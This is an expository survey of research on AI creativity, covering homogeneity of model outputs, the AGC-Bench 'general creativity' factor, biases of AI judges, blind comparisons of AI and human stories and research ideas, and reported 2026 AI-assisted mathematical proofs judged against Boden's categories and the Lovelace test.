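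In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Switching models added little variety, since the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

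Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and probably a style, so they will look alike compared with answers about something else. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In Jiang and colleagues' data, such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the original baseline suggested.

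Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors form two clusters. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, with many other comparisons making up the rest. Some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaver in 3.3%. The original description was therefore wrong, but the correction hardly makes the models look more varied. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which made it an unusually favourable example for the claim that models give similar answers.

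Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, which is a more serious gap. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human answers might use that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers but suspected that AI had written most of them. On the DAT, which does provide a human comparison, people's word lists were far more varied than the models'. However, naming unrelated nouns is a much narrower task than most chatbot requests.

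Better instructions may help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't increase significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

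### Three years of models

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found signs that models' answers are becoming more alike as models improve. They gave the AUT, with ten objects, and Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine successive periods and, within each period, measured the distance between answers from different companies' models.

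On the AUT, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the 100 everyday requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that a few companies with many models weren't driving the trend, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the distance fell every time on both sets of requests.

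If the trend is real, asking a second company's chatbot for fresh ideas is less useful than it was in 2023. Patel and colleagues' further suggestion that models are becoming less creative doesn't follow, because two models could both improve and still become more alike, as two students might if they read the same good books.

The fall on the AUT may also exaggerate how much the models' ideas have converged. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model for each object and compared each list of uses as a single text. Models that had come to produce lists with a similar layout or length could therefore look more alike even if they suggested different uses for the brick.

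## AGC-Bench and the claim of a single creative ability

Schapiro and colleagues' word tests gave little support to the idea of a single creative ability, but a much larger study, *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, July 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared 83 language models on 67 tests of creativity and found that models that did well in one area, such as humour, generally did well in the others too. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues call the question "artificial general creativity", by analogy with AGI. If models have a single creative ability, one score could describe it, much as an IQ score is supposed to describe general intelligence.

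Psychologists have long argued about whether people have a single creative ability. Someone who writes good poetry isn't necessarily inventive at engineering, and surveys of creative achievements find only moderate links between fields.

### From 3,101 papers to 67 tests

Beaty and colleagues built AGC-Bench from existing benchmarks. They started with 3,101 papers on AI and creativity from 2018 to 2025. GPT-4.1 screened the titles and abstracts and kept 683, of which 431 had publicly available code or data. Graduate students reviewed those 431 and approved 283, which yielded 497 different benchmarks.

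Many of the 497 were off topic or too hard to run. An AI coding agent converted 159 into a common format, with people checking its work, and 78 datasets made the first release. The analysis leaves out 11 that depend on images. The other 67 fall into six domains:

| Domain | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Name ten words that are as different as possible |
| Problem solving | Open a jammed desk drawer using a coffee mug, a shoebox, pyjamas and other objects |
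| STEM | Suggest follow-up research for a scientific paper |
| Stories | Write about an art student's feelings during a session in a darkroom |
| Figurative language | Turn "I wrestled with this decision for years" into a metaphor |
| Humour | Write a witty observation about everyday life |

Each model answered up to 50 items per dataset, and the researchers scored the answers using the method from each dataset's original paper. They then converted every score into standard deviations above or below the average model, so that they could average results from different scales. Claude Opus 4.7 came first at 0.80, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at 0.74. Developers have since released stronger models, so the ranking is dated.

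### Where the 81.5% comes from

The main result is that a single factor explains 81.5% of the variance in the six domain scores. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. For example, if pupils who are good at algebra also tend to be good at geometry, one quantity, "mathematical ability", might summarise both.

Suppose there are only two domains, stories and humour, and the scores in each are rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best single summary captures 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 of that total, or 90%. This 1.8 is called the first eigenvalue. The remaining 0.2 is the second eigenvalue, which measures how much models differ in their relative strength at stories and humour.

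With six domains, the eigenvalues add up to 6. The first would be about 1 if the domains were unrelated, and 6 if every model did equally well in all six. Beaty and colleagues found 4.89, or 81.5% of the total, and the other five were all below 0.5. In 1,000 sets of random numbers of the same size, the first eigenvalue rarely passed 1.53, so chance can't explain the result.

If all pairs of domains had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 5r. An eigenvalue of 4.89 therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.78 between two domains. That is high, but models can still specialize. Kimi K2.5, for example, led problem solving but did not reach the top five in any other domain.

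The researchers repeated the analysis on parts of the data:

| Data | First eigenvalue | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All six domains | 4.89 of 6 | 81.5% |
| After removing the effect of a reasoning test | 4.61 of 6 | 76.8% |
| Without stories, the largest domain | 4.07 of 5 | 81.4% |
| Only datasets scored by a formula | 3.68 of 5 | 73.6% |
| Only datasets scored by AI judges | 4.28 of 5 | 85.5% |

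A single factor dominated every time. The harder question is what it consists of.

### Why CreativityPrism found weaker links

In *CreativityPrism*, an earlier and smaller study, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between domains. They tested 17 models on eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning (mathematics and coding), using 17 measures. The average correlation was 0.49 between measures from the same domain and 0.34 between measures from different domains. They concluded that doing well in one domain rarely carries over to another.

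Much of the disagreement comes from what each team correlated. Hou and colleagues compared individual measures, while Beaty and colleagues first averaged many datasets into a domain score. Averaging cancels out the quirks of single tests, which raises correlations. CreativityPrism reports an average score per domain for each model, and the correlations between those averages work out at 0.62 to 0.68, not far below 0.78.

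Averaging can also hide real differences between measures. In CreativityPrism, measures of novelty correlated weakly or even negatively with other measures, including each other. This is partly due to a flawed coding score, which counts the techniques in a program that human solutions don't use, so a program that doesn't work can score as highly original. But Hou and colleagues also point out that novelty is always relative to something, and their tasks compare answers with different things, such as web text, known solutions or common associations. AGC-Bench averages all of a dataset's measures, so an original but careless model could get the same score as a careful but dull one.

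Variety may not follow the single factor either. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, had models write ten possible next steps at each point in a task. They grouped steps with the same meaning and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the groups. In the Llama and Vicuna families, this variety stayed level or fell as models became larger or newer. AGC-Bench scores, however, rose with size (a correlation of 0.69 among 42 open-weight models). The Llama and Vicuna models are old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones, but it fits the repetitiveness that Jiang and colleagues found in chatbots' answers.

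### Is the factor just general quality?

General ability can make scores on unrelated tests rise together, so it could produce a strong first factor by itself. Beaty and colleagues therefore compared AGC-Bench scores with tests of other abilities. The correlation was 0.55 with a reasoning test and 0.62 with the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The reasoning test uses letter puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?", but with shuffled alphabets so that models can't rely on familiar sequences. The researchers conclude that creativity is related to intelligence but separable from it.

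The evidence for separability is weaker than it appears. An appendix reports a correlation of 0.77 between the creativity factor and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and work as an agent, though another passage gives 0.69. The researchers prefer the letter puzzles because the index mixes several abilities. That makes sense for isolating reasoning, but checking whether the factor is general quality requires a mixture. Removing the effect of the letter puzzles, as in the second row of the table above, doesn't rule out general quality, just as removing the effect of mental arithmetic from pupils' grades would still leave a general difference between strong and weak pupils.

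The models' judgments of creative work are a better argument for something specific to creativity. People had already rated 1,862 answers to creative tasks, and the models rated the same answers. Models with higher AGC-Bench scores agreed more with the human raters (a correlation of 0.66), and the correlation was still 0.34 after the researchers controlled for reasoning and knowledge. So the score carries some information that the reasoning and knowledge tests lack, though less than the 0.66 correlation suggests.

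Wang, Huang and colleagues encountered the same difficulty using a different approach in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (October 2026). They proposed that creativity tests all ask for good answers in situations that rarely come up. They measured rarity by the share of four-word sequences in a prompt and its answers that never appear in the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. Across 15 benchmarks, the creativity tests generally contained rarer material than ordinary tests in the same field.

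They then split individual benchmarks into five groups of items, from the most common to the rarest, and ranked up to 26 open-weight models on each group. They compared these rankings with LMArena's creative-writing ranking, which is based on users' votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

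| Items | Creative-writing benchmark (τ) | Graduate science questions (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common fifth | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Rarest fifth | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A τ of 0.39 means the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with 53% for a τ of 0.06. The rarer items therefore seem to be better predictors of what users like, although each group contains only about 25 to 50 items. Across eight writing benchmarks, the link with rarity was weak.

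Oddly, though, graduate science questions predict votes on creative writing as well as a creative-writing test does. General quality would explain this. Wang and colleagues say that they didn't separate creativity from general capability, and that LMArena's creative-writing ranking closely follows its overall ranking. So even human voters may largely favor the model that is better overall, whatever the task.

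### Correcting the judges for leniency

The factor could also come partly from bias in how the AI judges score answers. If they give higher scores to long, polished answers, a model that writes them will gain points for jokes, stories and metaphors alike, and the domains will look more closely related than they are.

Beaty and colleagues dealt with one part of this problem, which is that some judges give higher marks than others. Three models served as judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini), and two of the three rated each of about 92,000 answers. The researchers then fitted a formula for the chance that a judge gives an answer at least a certain mark:

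chance = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, b is how good an answer must be before the judge is likely to give that mark, and a is how sharply the chance of that mark rises with quality. A lenient judge has a low b. GPT-4.1 mini's b was typically −0.90 and Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.04. With a = 1, an average answer (θ = 0) would have a 71% chance of the mark from GPT-4.1 mini and a 49% chance from Gemini. Fitting all the ratings together let the researchers estimate θ without penalising an answer for having drawn the stricter judges.

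The corrected ranking correlated at 0.95 with a single judge's ranking, so leniency hadn't distorted the results much. But the formula can't detect a preference that all three judges share, because it counts whatever they agree on as quality.

Such a shared preference does seem to exist. Beaty and colleagues used the corrected ratings to train a cheaper judge, AGC-Judge, and tested it on 718 short stories from an earlier study. Human readers had rated the stories by people and by GPT-4 almost identically, at 2.93 and 2.94 out of 5. AGC-Judge rated the human stories 2.47 and the GPT-4 stories 2.98. The earlier study's own GPT judge was more biased, rating the human stories 3.09 and the GPT-4 stories 3.92.

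A single factor still explained 73.6% of the variance in the datasets scored by formula, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend only on judges' taste. But many of these formulas check for an exact answer or for overlap with a reference text, so they reward correct or conventional answers at least as much as original ones. The formula-scored datasets may therefore measure general quality, and the judged datasets may still measure the judges' taste.

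### What the critics of AI judges found

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared an AI judge with 115 people. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and hid who had written them. Human readers rated the creativity of the human stories at 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories at 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the human stories at 4.90 and gave every AI story a 5.

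The judge was also poor at telling the human stories apart. Its ratings agreed only weakly with people's on creativity (τ = 0.23) and almost not at all on surprise (τ = 0.01). Human readers' creativity ratings correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated mainly with the amount of detail.

These results come from one judge, which is older than the models it judged and gave nearly everything top marks. The human ratings are also noisy, with only about two readers per story, so even a perfect judge couldn't have agreed with them closely. Tutone and colleagues call the problem self-preference, but Llama, the judge, wrote none of the stories, so a general bias toward AI-written prose is a better description.

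Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether AI judges can tell creative from uncreative work. They used film plots by people and by language models, unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems, and papers that a major AI conference had accepted or rejected. The judge sorted the plots correctly 51% of the time and the papers 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Its scores for the papers' contribution correlated at only 0.16 with the human reviewers' scores. When the researchers asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones.

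The 51% is less damning than it sounds. To count as creative, a plot needed at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and only three of the 300 plots managed it. Unlike the judge in Tutone and colleagues' study, this judge clearly preferred the human plots, rating them 2.69 on average against 2.02 for the AI plots. It could tell the groups apart but scored too strictly for the cut-off. The labels are also debatable, because Lu and colleagues counted every AI-written plot as uncreative and every accepted paper as creative. The contradictory verdicts are harder to excuse because they don't depend on the labels.

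Simpler automatic measures did no better. The Creativity Index, which checks how much of a text's wording already appears on the web, separated the human plots from the AI ones. But it can miss new ideas expressed in ordinary words, and it gave almost identical scores to conventional and unconventional solutions.

Researchers can choose judges more carefully. Hou and colleagues kept a measure only if human raters agreed reasonably well with each other and the AI judge agreed with them about as well as another person would. They dropped originality on the Torrance tests because the human raters didn't agree well enough. Without that agreement, there isn't a stable human standard for a judge to match.

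### Asking for creativity, and comparing models with people

Beaty and colleagues also tested whether attempts to make a model more creative change its creativity scores. They told 18 models to "be creative" or to "be effective", and separately switched reasoning on and off in ten models. The instruction to be creative raised scores by an average of 1.40 times the standard deviation of the change across models, compared with only 0.34 times for reasoning.

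They take this as evidence that the benchmark measures creativity and not reasoning, but the experiment didn't use the 67 datasets. It used five separate tasks, such as finding new uses for a brick, and a computer scored the novelty and diversity of the wording. Asking a model to be creative would probably raise its novelty score even if its ideas weren't good. A validity check passed 99.4% of the answers, so few were nonsense, but they could still be mediocre. Wang and colleagues found that most methods for making models more creative increased novelty but lowered the quality of answers on rare material. Doubling the temperature, for instance, raised novelty by 37% and cut that quality by 55%.

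On the same five tasks, the best of 201 people scored 0.65 and the best of 80 models, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. The lead is small and rests on one person, and comparing top scores favors the larger group. Models were more consistent than people across the five tasks (0.64 against 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency), which is the main evidence that creativity is more general in models than in people.

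However, the models' scores on these tasks correlated at only 0.56 with their scores on the main benchmark, about the same as the main benchmark's correlation with the letter puzzles. Ministral 8B, a small model, went from 69th place on the main benchmark to 3rd on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 14th to last. If both sets of tests measured one general creative ability, their rankings should agree much more closely.

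## Stories, research ideas and proofs as evidence of creativity

Most of the creativity tests described so far score small exercises, such as listing uses for a brick. Researchers can also judge creativity by finished work that people would value anyway, such as a short story, a research project or a mathematical proof. Judgments of stories depend largely on readers' taste. Researchers can test an idea for an experiment more strictly, by running the experiment, and a proof most strictly of all, because a computer can check every step.

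### Expert writers mark the stories

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests, which score how people come up with ideas, to score finished stories. Their version keeps the original four headings and has 14 yes-or-no questions, including whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés. Ten creative writers used the questions to mark 48 short stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude each wrote 12 from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots.

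On average, the magazine's stories passed about 12 of the 14 tests. Stories by Claude and GPT-4 passed about four, and those by GPT-3.5 passed about one. The researchers also had language models mark the stories, but no model's marks correlated positively with the experts'.

In the Consensual Assessment Technique, an established way to judge creative work, experts in a field apply their own standards. This doesn't require an exact definition of creativity, but the result depends on which works the experts compare. *The New Yorker*'s editors had already picked those 12 stories from a very large number of submissions, and most people's short stories would probably fail many of the tests too. So the models of 2023 wrote far worse than leading professionals, but not necessarily worse than people in general.

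### Training a model on one author's books

A follow-up two years later, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), had people and AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The human writers had trained in master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs). Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and 516 other college graduates made 10,920 judgements.

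At first the models worked only from a prompt. The study reports preferences as odds ratios, which are below 1 when readers favoured the human passages and above 1 when they favoured the AI's. The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writers on both style (0.16) and quality (0.13). The other readers had no clear preference on style (1.06) and mildly preferred the AI's writing quality (1.82), choosing the AI passage in only 50% to 62% of the quality comparisons, depending on the model.

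The general readers also disagreed a great deal with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. The general readers' average therefore combines very different tastes.

The researchers then fine-tuned versions of ChatGPT, training each one further on a single author's complete works. The MFA-trained readers now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, and the general readers preferred them by a wider margin. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers' analysis suggests that fine-tuning helped mainly by removing clichés and other habits that make AI prose recognizable.

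The 2023 and 2025 studies used different tests, so they don't show that AI went from failing to passing the same test in two years. The 2023 test used whole stories, and several of its questions concerned plot and character, which hardly matter in the 450-word passages of the 2025 study. The 2025 study also compared the AI with trained writers imitating other authors, not with those authors themselves. The fine-tuned model wrote in a style that a person had invented, which takes skill to do well but is weaker evidence of originality than inventing a style.

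### Research ideas, before and after the experiment

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University ran a similar blind comparison of research ideas. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote ideas for new projects, and others reviewed those ideas alongside ideas from an AI system, without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

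The AI system looked up relevant papers and generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, which fits the repetition that other researchers later found in chatbots' answers. After removing the duplicates, the system ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, in which each idea is repeatedly compared with another that has a similar record. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas more novel than the experts', 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes this as a pattern in early studies, in which AI ideas seemed highly novel but often less feasible than human ones.

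But reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, tested those guesses. The team recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by an expert or by the AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and described the results in a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

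*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later paper on how research projects develop from one another, lists how much the average ratings changed once the work was done:

| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human ones, by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the AI's ideas no longer led, scoring 4.13 to the human ideas' 4.78. With only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

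The main reason for the fall is that reviewers of a finished project can see the results, and an idea that seemed bold as a proposal may turn out badly. Reviewers also apply stricter standards to a finished experiment than to a plan for one. The team ruled out two other explanations, that researchers had spoiled the AI's ideas by altering them or by replacing the proposed way of evaluating them.

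Stricter standards can't be the whole explanation either, because the reviewers also applied them to the human ideas, whose scores barely fell except in the overall rating. The AI's ideas probably sounded better than they were. A language model trained on a great many papers can reproduce what a promising proposal looks like, but unlike most of the human experts, it had never run an experiment in which a promising idea failed.

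Even the novelty ratings fell by about a point, though carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. The reviewers' initial novelty ratings must therefore have depended partly on something other than novelty, perhaps how exciting the idea sounded. This makes ratings of untried ideas weak evidence of creativity, especially of the usefulness that the standard definition requires. The ideas also came from a 2024 system, and newer models may be better at predicting which ideas will work.

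The team suggested that AI systems should learn from the outcomes of experiments, so that failures improve the next round of ideas. In most sciences, each outcome takes weeks of work, but in mathematics an AI system can get one from a proof-checking program without waiting for an experiment.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT.

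Suppose a caterer can put each dish on the menu or leave it off. Every guest names three wishes, such as "fish, or no nuts, or ice cream", and is satisfied if at least one is met. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any menu would satisfy every guest. In the usual terms, each dish is a true-or-false variable, and each guest's set of wishes is a clause.

With n dishes there are 2^n possible menus. For n = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that checked a trillion menus per second would need 40 billion years to try them all. Cleverer methods skip most of the menus. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 1.618^n. For n = 100 that is about 8 × 10^20 steps, or 25 years on the same computer. But each extra dish still multiplies the time by 1.618, so this method also soon becomes impractical as the list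 grows.

Both running times have the form 2^(cn), where c is 1 for exhaustive search and about 0.69 for the 1985 algorithm. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can bring c below some unspecified number greater than zero.

A subexponential algorithm's exponent still grows as the list gets longer, but it shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n. If an algorithm took 2^√n steps, for example, it would need only 2^10, or 1,024, steps for 100 dishes. Mathematicians write any running time of this kind as 2^o(n).

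OpenAI's algorithm is subexponential, but its exponent shrinks far more slowly than that. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, the exponent is at most a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is half of n when n is 2^256, and a sixteenth of n when n is 2^65,536. The fraction keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually drops below any limit the hypothesis could set.

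The new algorithm does not help with 100 dishes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in the algorithm's paper that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the variables and clauses number at least 2^131,071, which is more than any computer could store. The result is valuable for theory because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis and can no longer rely on it, though their conclusions may still be true. It gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

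### What the models did, and who checked them

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the process, very roughly the length of 100 novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to present the result more clearly. The site where they posted the paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, of which people understand "some parts".

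Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Unlike an AI judge's verdict, the result can't be influenced by confident prose. However, the check doesn't establish that the statement proved in Lean matches the authors' description of it in English.

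Someone has to make that comparison separately. Szeider did so for OpenAI's proof and found that the Lean statement was correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it also refutes the hypothesis. For Anthropic's proof, AI models wrote the Lean version and compared it with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Models from the same family could miss the same differences between the two versions, but this doesn't affect Lean's check of the steps.

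People also soon began to work through the argument. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a weaker bound. In late November, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI also arranged for three experts to study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis.

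### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. Riemann linked their pattern to the inputs at which a certain function equals zero, and conjectured that all the inputs that matter lie on a single line. Many mathematicians considered this the most important unsolved problem in their field.

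When someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it didn't find a proof but did improve a partial result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude, drawing on decades of their work, raised this bound to 67.2%. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis and that human experts had worked out how the proof goes.

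The full proof, 17 million lines of Lean, came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical language. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

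The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that definition, the Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true but doesn't prove it. The dispute is partly about a word, but it matters here because the standard definition of creativity requires a work to be valuable as well as new. The Riemann proof is valuable because it answers with certainty a question that mathematicians had asked for 167 years. Mathematicians also value proofs for methods that can be applied elsewhere, and so far nobody has been able to extract any from this one.

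The mathematician Terence Tao argued in the summer, before these results, that his profession should care less about who proves something first and more about explaining it well. In the last stage of this work, which he calls canonicalization, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". The 3-SAT result began this stage within days.

### Who deserves the credit

Whether a proof is original depends partly on how much of it the machine contributed. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but they usually cite it, so readers can see which part is new. This can be harder to see in AI proofs.

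In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about whether the proof had drawn on outside mathematicians' unpublished research. OpenAI denied that it had, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

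A model's proof can seem original when the model has seen it before, a problem known as contamination. Open problems test originality much better than textbook exercises because a proof that nobody has found can't be in the training data. But an unpublished draft of a proof could still reach a model if, for example, its author had asked a chatbot for help. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing what the developer's models had access to.

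Sometimes it is clear what a model added to earlier work. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about games that two players play many times at once, using quantum physics to coordinate. He showed that their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds grows, but couldn't show that it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model later proved that it does. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* says that the model's proof starts where his paper stopped and uses further techniques to get past the limits of his approach. About a month earlier, he had tried the problem on GPT-5.5 without much success.

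### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden's division of creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformational helps to show what kind of originality these proofs have.

Many of the proofs look combinational. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, using tools that mathematicians already had but hadn't applied to this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that "the model did not invent something fundamentally new". The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also combines known tools. Kintali's simplified version uses four main techniques, and one of them, sparsification, comes from Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and a colleague.

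Boden expected combinational creativity to be the hardest kind for a machine, because the machine has to recognise the few combinations worth having. A model that finds a combination experts missed for decades has met that requirement, at least in mathematics.

Other results fit her description of exploration, finding new things within accepted rules. Raising the figure from 41.6% to 67.2% is an example, since mathematicians had been increasing it for decades. Yuen's problem may be another, though the new techniques could have stretched the rules.

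It is harder to find a clear case of transformation, in which a change to the rules makes new ideas possible. The best candidate is the 3-SAT result, which disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many computer scientists had treated the hypothesis as a working rule about which algorithms could exist, much as chemists once assumed that carbon atoms formed only strings. They can now look for algorithms that the rule had excluded. But they already knew the hypothesis might be false, and the proof seems to rely largely on familiar methods, so the thinking behind the result may not be transformational even though its consequences are.

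Until someone understands the Riemann proof, nobody can tell whether it contains a profound new idea or an enormous number of routine steps.

### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

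1. It produces some output, such as a story or a proof.
2. The output is not a fluke, such as a hardware error, but comes from processes that the machine can repeat.
3. The machine's designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written a program called BRUTUS that composed stories about betrayal. It failed their test because they knew exactly how it put a story together.

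The model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis seems to pass. It produced an algorithm, and the result is unlikely to be a fluke because models from two companies reached similar results independently at about the same time. It is less clear whether the model meets the third condition. Anthropic's engineers can explain how they trained Claude, but nobody can trace how its billions of numerical settings led to this algorithm. But they could read the 14 million tokens it wrote along the way. If those tokens show how one idea led to the next, some people would call that an explanation.

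Even a clear pass on the Lovelace test wouldn't mean much, because language models pass it too easily. GPT-5.4 reliably puts "quasar" in its lists of unrelated words, and its designers probably couldn't explain why it prefers that word to "glacier". So "quasar" would pass the test, just as the refutation would. The test seemed demanding in 2001 because people wrote programs by hand and could usually explain what the programs did. With a language model, it mainly measures how poorly people understand the machine, not how creative it is.

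The Lovelace test depends on whether people can explain how a machine arrived at its output, whereas Buzzard's complaint about the Riemann proof is that people don't understand the output itself. A short, elegant proof could pass the test even if every mathematician understood it.

### Is mathematics a special case?

On one reading, the proofs of 2026 show that AI can be creative. They are new in history, not only to the machine, so they meet the stricter of Boden's two senses of "new". They are also valuable, since mathematicians had wanted these answers for decades or longer. Their success did not depend on a reader's taste or a lenient AI judge.

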